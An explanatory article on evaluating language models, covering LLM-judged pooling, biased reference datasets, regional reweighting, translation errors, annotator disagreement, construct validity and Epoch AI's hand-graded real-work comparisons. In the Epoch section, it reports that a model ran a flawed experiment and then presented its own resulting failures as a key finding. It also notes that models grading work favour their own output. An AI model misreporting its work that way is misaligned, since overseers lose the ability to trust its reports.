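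In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 search systems on four benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. They first imitated ordinary pooling by counting documents as irrelevant if only one family of systems had found them. This reversed 19 comparisons between systems. Judging those documents necessarily restored all 19, because the full set of judgments was the standard of comparison.

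Judging each system separately would have taken about 1.9 million judgments, but the systems found so many of the same documents that 650,000 were enough. Adding new systems rarely changed the ranking of the earlier ones. When Nelson and colleagues added the systems in 500 random orders per benchmark, only pairs whose final scores were less than 0.001 apart changed places.

This removes the advantage of having been tested first, but the judge may still favour some systems over others. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that language models were more lenient than human judges and favoured search systems that themselves used language models to rank results. Hiding the source doesn't prevent this if the judge and the search system assess relevance in similar ways.

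Gienapp and colleagues train a small classifier for each search topic on one person's relevance judgments, then use it to judge new documents by that person's standard. About 128 human judgments per topic were enough to make comparisons more reliable than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. A collection of 50 topics would need about 6,400 judgments, which is far more human work than having a language model judge everything, but less than a tenth of what TREC-8 needed.

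## What happens when the reference data is biased?

A dataset can contain a correct and complete answer to every question and still give a misleading score. Its makers may have asked mostly about one part of the world, let one group of people decide which answers count as right, or tested only abilities that are easy to score.

### Too many questions from one region

Suppose 85% of a dataset's questions concern region A, where a model gets 90% right, and 15% concern region B, where it gets 60% right. The dashboard shows 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 60 = 85.5%. But if 60% of the model's users live in region B and people ask about their own region, the expected accuracy is 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 60 = 72%.

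Statisticians call the second calculation *reweighting*. If *u* is a slice's share of users and *a* is the model's accuracy on that slice, then

expected accuracy = sum of (u × a) over all slices

The software can get the same result by weighting each question by its slice's share of users divided by the slice's share of questions. A question about region A then has a weight of 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and one about region B has a weight of 0.60 / 0.15, or 4.

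The large weight on region B also magnifies chance variation. If *n* is the number of questions in a slice, the variance of the reweighted score is

sum of u² × a(1 − a) / n over all slices

Only 30 of the 200 questions are about region B. The 95% margin of error is about 11 points, compared with about 5 for the original score. Adding 100 questions about region B would cut the margin to about 5 points, while adding 100 in the original proportions would cut it only to about 9.

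Reweighting also fails if a slice's questions don't resemble what its users ask. Suppose all 30 questions about region B come from a driving test, while people there mostly ask about taxes and benefits, which the model gets right only 45% of the time. The true figure is then 63%, not 72%, and more driving questions would only make the wrong figure look more precise. (A feature's label can mislead for the same reason, if the passages behind it come from a single collection.)

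Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages, but its questions are biased towards North America and Europe. For the *Global MMLU* audit (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. They marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The Moral Scenarios subject asks for judgements by US moral standards, so even a perfect Yoruba translation would still test models on those standards.

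The audit also compared how 14 models ranked on each subset with how they ranked on the full sample. Across languages, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the culturally neutral questions and 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones. This suggests that cultural content affects the rankings, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking on them would be closer to the full ranking even if culture made no difference.

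### Translated and local tests

Translation also adds errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied 651 machine-translated questions from three benchmarks. In a French version of an MMLU question, the moral judgement "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. In Danish, a question about stopping distance became one about stopping time.

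Eight models answered the questions in English and in translation. A translation error was associated with a drop of 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, after allowing for faults in the English text and for whether the model had solved the English version. GPT-5.2, one of four models that marked the errors, found that 63% of the answers were to questions with at least one translation error. Based on its labels, the drop was 6.8 points, so if the errors caused it, they lowered the average score by roughly 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points. The study can't prove that they did, since questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer. When Thellmann and colleagues estimated each model's score without the errors, the ranking hardly changed.

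A translated test may rank models differently from one written locally. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on seven tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was as high as 0.89 when the local test covered ordinary school or university subjects, meaning that about 94% of pairs kept their order. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, meaning that about 75% of pairs did. Part of that difference may come from the format, because those questions were the only ones without answer options.

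Some newer benchmarks therefore collect questions in each language from local sources. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 for *INCLUDE-2.0*, mostly from exams, covering 91 languages and 86 countries. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score of the models they tested, but in 36 languages at least one other model beat it. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of these languages, so many of the other 28 differences could be due to chance.

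That average counts every language equally, so Jju, a Nigerian language, has as much weight as Spanish. A company whose users mostly speak Spanish would need different weights. It would also need results by country, because the gain from asking models in Spanish instead of English varied between Spanish-speaking countries.

Four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources, such as traditional musical instruments, than on widely documented facts about a region. On 13.6% of the regional questions, models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of such questions. Romanou and colleagues interpret these results as showing facts the models don't know, which is plausible, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

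### Whose answer counts?

Some questions in INCLUDE-2.0 have different right answers in different countries. The voting age is 16 in Austria and 18 in most other countries. Dataset makers can solve this by storing an answer for each place, as with rules that differ between the UK's nations. But people in one place may disagree about a judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive, and dataset makers usually settle this by majority vote.

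Suppose six of ten annotators find a joke harmless and four find it offensive. The dataset stores "harmless", as if all ten had agreed. If the four are the only annotators who belong to the group the joke is about, the label leaves out the views of the people the joke most affects.

Hiring more annotators can make this worse. Suppose 30% of a population would call the joke offensive. If the makers pick three people at random, a majority of them will call it offensive about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% if they pick eleven. The labels become more consistent, but they reflect less of the disagreement in the population.

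A majority vote can completely hide disagreement among annotators. In the MMLU audit, the majority labels mark every sampled question in Moral Scenarios as culturally sensitive, although Singh and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about that subject than about any other.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, three professional annotators for each language, all native speakers, judged whether each of 100 questions required culture-specific knowledge. They were unanimous on 91% of the Estonian questions but 65% of the Norwegian ones. The other 35 Norwegian labels came from votes of two to one, so a different choice of annotators might have reversed them. When annotators chose among four types of knowledge instead of two, all three gave different answers on 23 of the 500 questions, which left no majority.

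Labels can also depend on who assigns them. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, used GPT-4o to find culturally sensitive questions in English benchmarks. GPT-4o flagged significantly more questions than human experts did, and MuBench excluded all the questions GPT-4o flagged. The model's standard therefore determined which questions stayed in the test, rather than the experts' standard.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake, missing 38% of the culturally sensitive questions in a sample from MMLU but only 4% of those in the Nordic and Baltic tests. While developing their instructions for the model, Thellmann and colleagues noticed that it tended to overlook unstated American assumptions. Perhaps it treated them as neutral because they are common in its training data, and people who grew up with them might overlook them too.

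### Keeping the votes or choosing one answer

Dataset makers can preserve disagreement among annotators by storing the distribution of their votes, such as 60% "harmless" and 40% "offensive". This separates disputed items from clear ones and, if the makers also record annotators' backgrounds, can show which groups disagree. Anyone who needs a single answer can still calculate it from the votes, which would be lost if the dataset stored only that answer.

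The distribution also allows finer scoring. A model that gives "harmless" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 1 both match the majority, but the second is too sure of a disputed judgement. Its squared difference from the annotators' share of 0.6 is 0.16, while the first model's is 0.

The case for a single reference answer is strongest when the question is about a fact. If four of ten annotators get a person's birth year wrong, keeping their votes in the reference would reward models that repeat the mistake. Some uses also require a decision, such as whether a moderator should remove a post.

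Cost is another reason. Three annotators are enough for most majority votes, but not for measuring a distribution. Even with ten, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, and reducing that to 10 points takes about a hundred annotators. A reasonable compromise is to keep the existing votes, correct mistakes in factual items, and pay for larger panels only where people's judgements really differ.

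### Abilities that are hard to score

Reference answers are easiest to write for questions with one short answer, so benchmarks tend to test abilities that fit this format. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024.

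Exact matching provided at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and all of it in 40.7%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Most benchmarks (78.2%) included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has several competing meanings.

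Many of the benchmarks also reused questions that were easy to obtain, which can limit what a score means. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

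In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. But reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. The scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks ranked models alike than the ability they were supposed to measure.

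One benchmark in the study, BBQ, tests for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

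Strong models do well on most tests, and the analysis did not remove this general advantage, so it may account for some of the similarity between reasoning and knowledge tests. But it can't explain why tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders. That result would be expected if some models are more cautious overall.

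A yes-or-no label can also test only part of an ability. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) asked ten models whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture and had them explain their answers. On stories from 75 countries, the explanations scored only 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1 for covering the main points of the relevant custom. Vo and Koyejo conclude that scoring labels alone overstates cultural competence. The weak explanations support this, but the label scores are mixed evidence. With each type of answer weighted equally, models scored 0.74 on labels when they also had to explain them and 0.67 when they did not.

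### Epoch AI's comparison with real work

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Its staff also graded models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

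*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on a similar round in October, explains that the score is the share of rubric points that a model's work satisfies. Epoch would reject work that scored 65% or send it back for revision. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking its arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake.

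Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, and that models did worse on open-ended work. This helps explain why high benchmark scores don't make a model as good as an employee, but not why two models with similar scores differ so much. They may have different strengths that a single index doesn't show. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering.

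The hand-graded test also has sampling problems. All its tasks come from one research organisation, and the October round had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With so few tasks, two or three could account for much of a 17-point gap. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough at the first attempt. Dropping it keeps the test difficult but makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work models can do.

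Grading with a model is faster than grading by hand, but Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A reference answer can correct this bias when the task is to give a date or a formula. Charts and research plans have no such answer, so a biased model could pass work that Epoch's staff would reject.

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work on freelance projects with reference work by paid professionals. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and that Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. This method can score work that has many acceptable results, but the scores still depend on which professionals and evaluators the organisers choose.

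### What a dashboard can show

A dashboard can help readers notice an unbalanced dataset by showing a *coverage table*. The table below adds a third region to the earlier example.

| Region | Share of users | Questions | Accuracy, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 170 | 90% ± 5 |
| B | 50% | 30 | 60% ± 18 |
| C | 10% | 0 | Unknown |

The dashboard could let readers enter their own user shares for each region and recalculate the score. Here, the overall accuracy could be from 66% to 76%, depending on how the model does in region C, and sampling error in the other two regions would widen that range. Showing the range is more honest than leaving region C out of the average.

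Each slice needs its own question count and margin of error, and the labels that define the slices need checking. GPT-5.5 sorted the INCLUDE-2.0 questions by type of regional knowledge, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time, so some of the difference in scores between two slices may come from questions placed in the wrong slice.

For items that depend on judgement, the dashboard should show how many people voted, how the vote split, and which countries and languages the annotators came from. It should describe annotators only in broad groups, because an exact age, town and occupation could identify someone. It should also show how each benchmark scores its answers, so that readers don't assume that benchmarks with the same format test the same ability.

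A dashboard cannot calculate accuracy in region C, because nobody wrote questions about that region. It also cannot recover minority votes if the dataset's makers saved only the majority answer. It cannot show whether a model can plan a good experiment unless someone has asked the model for a plan and judged the result.
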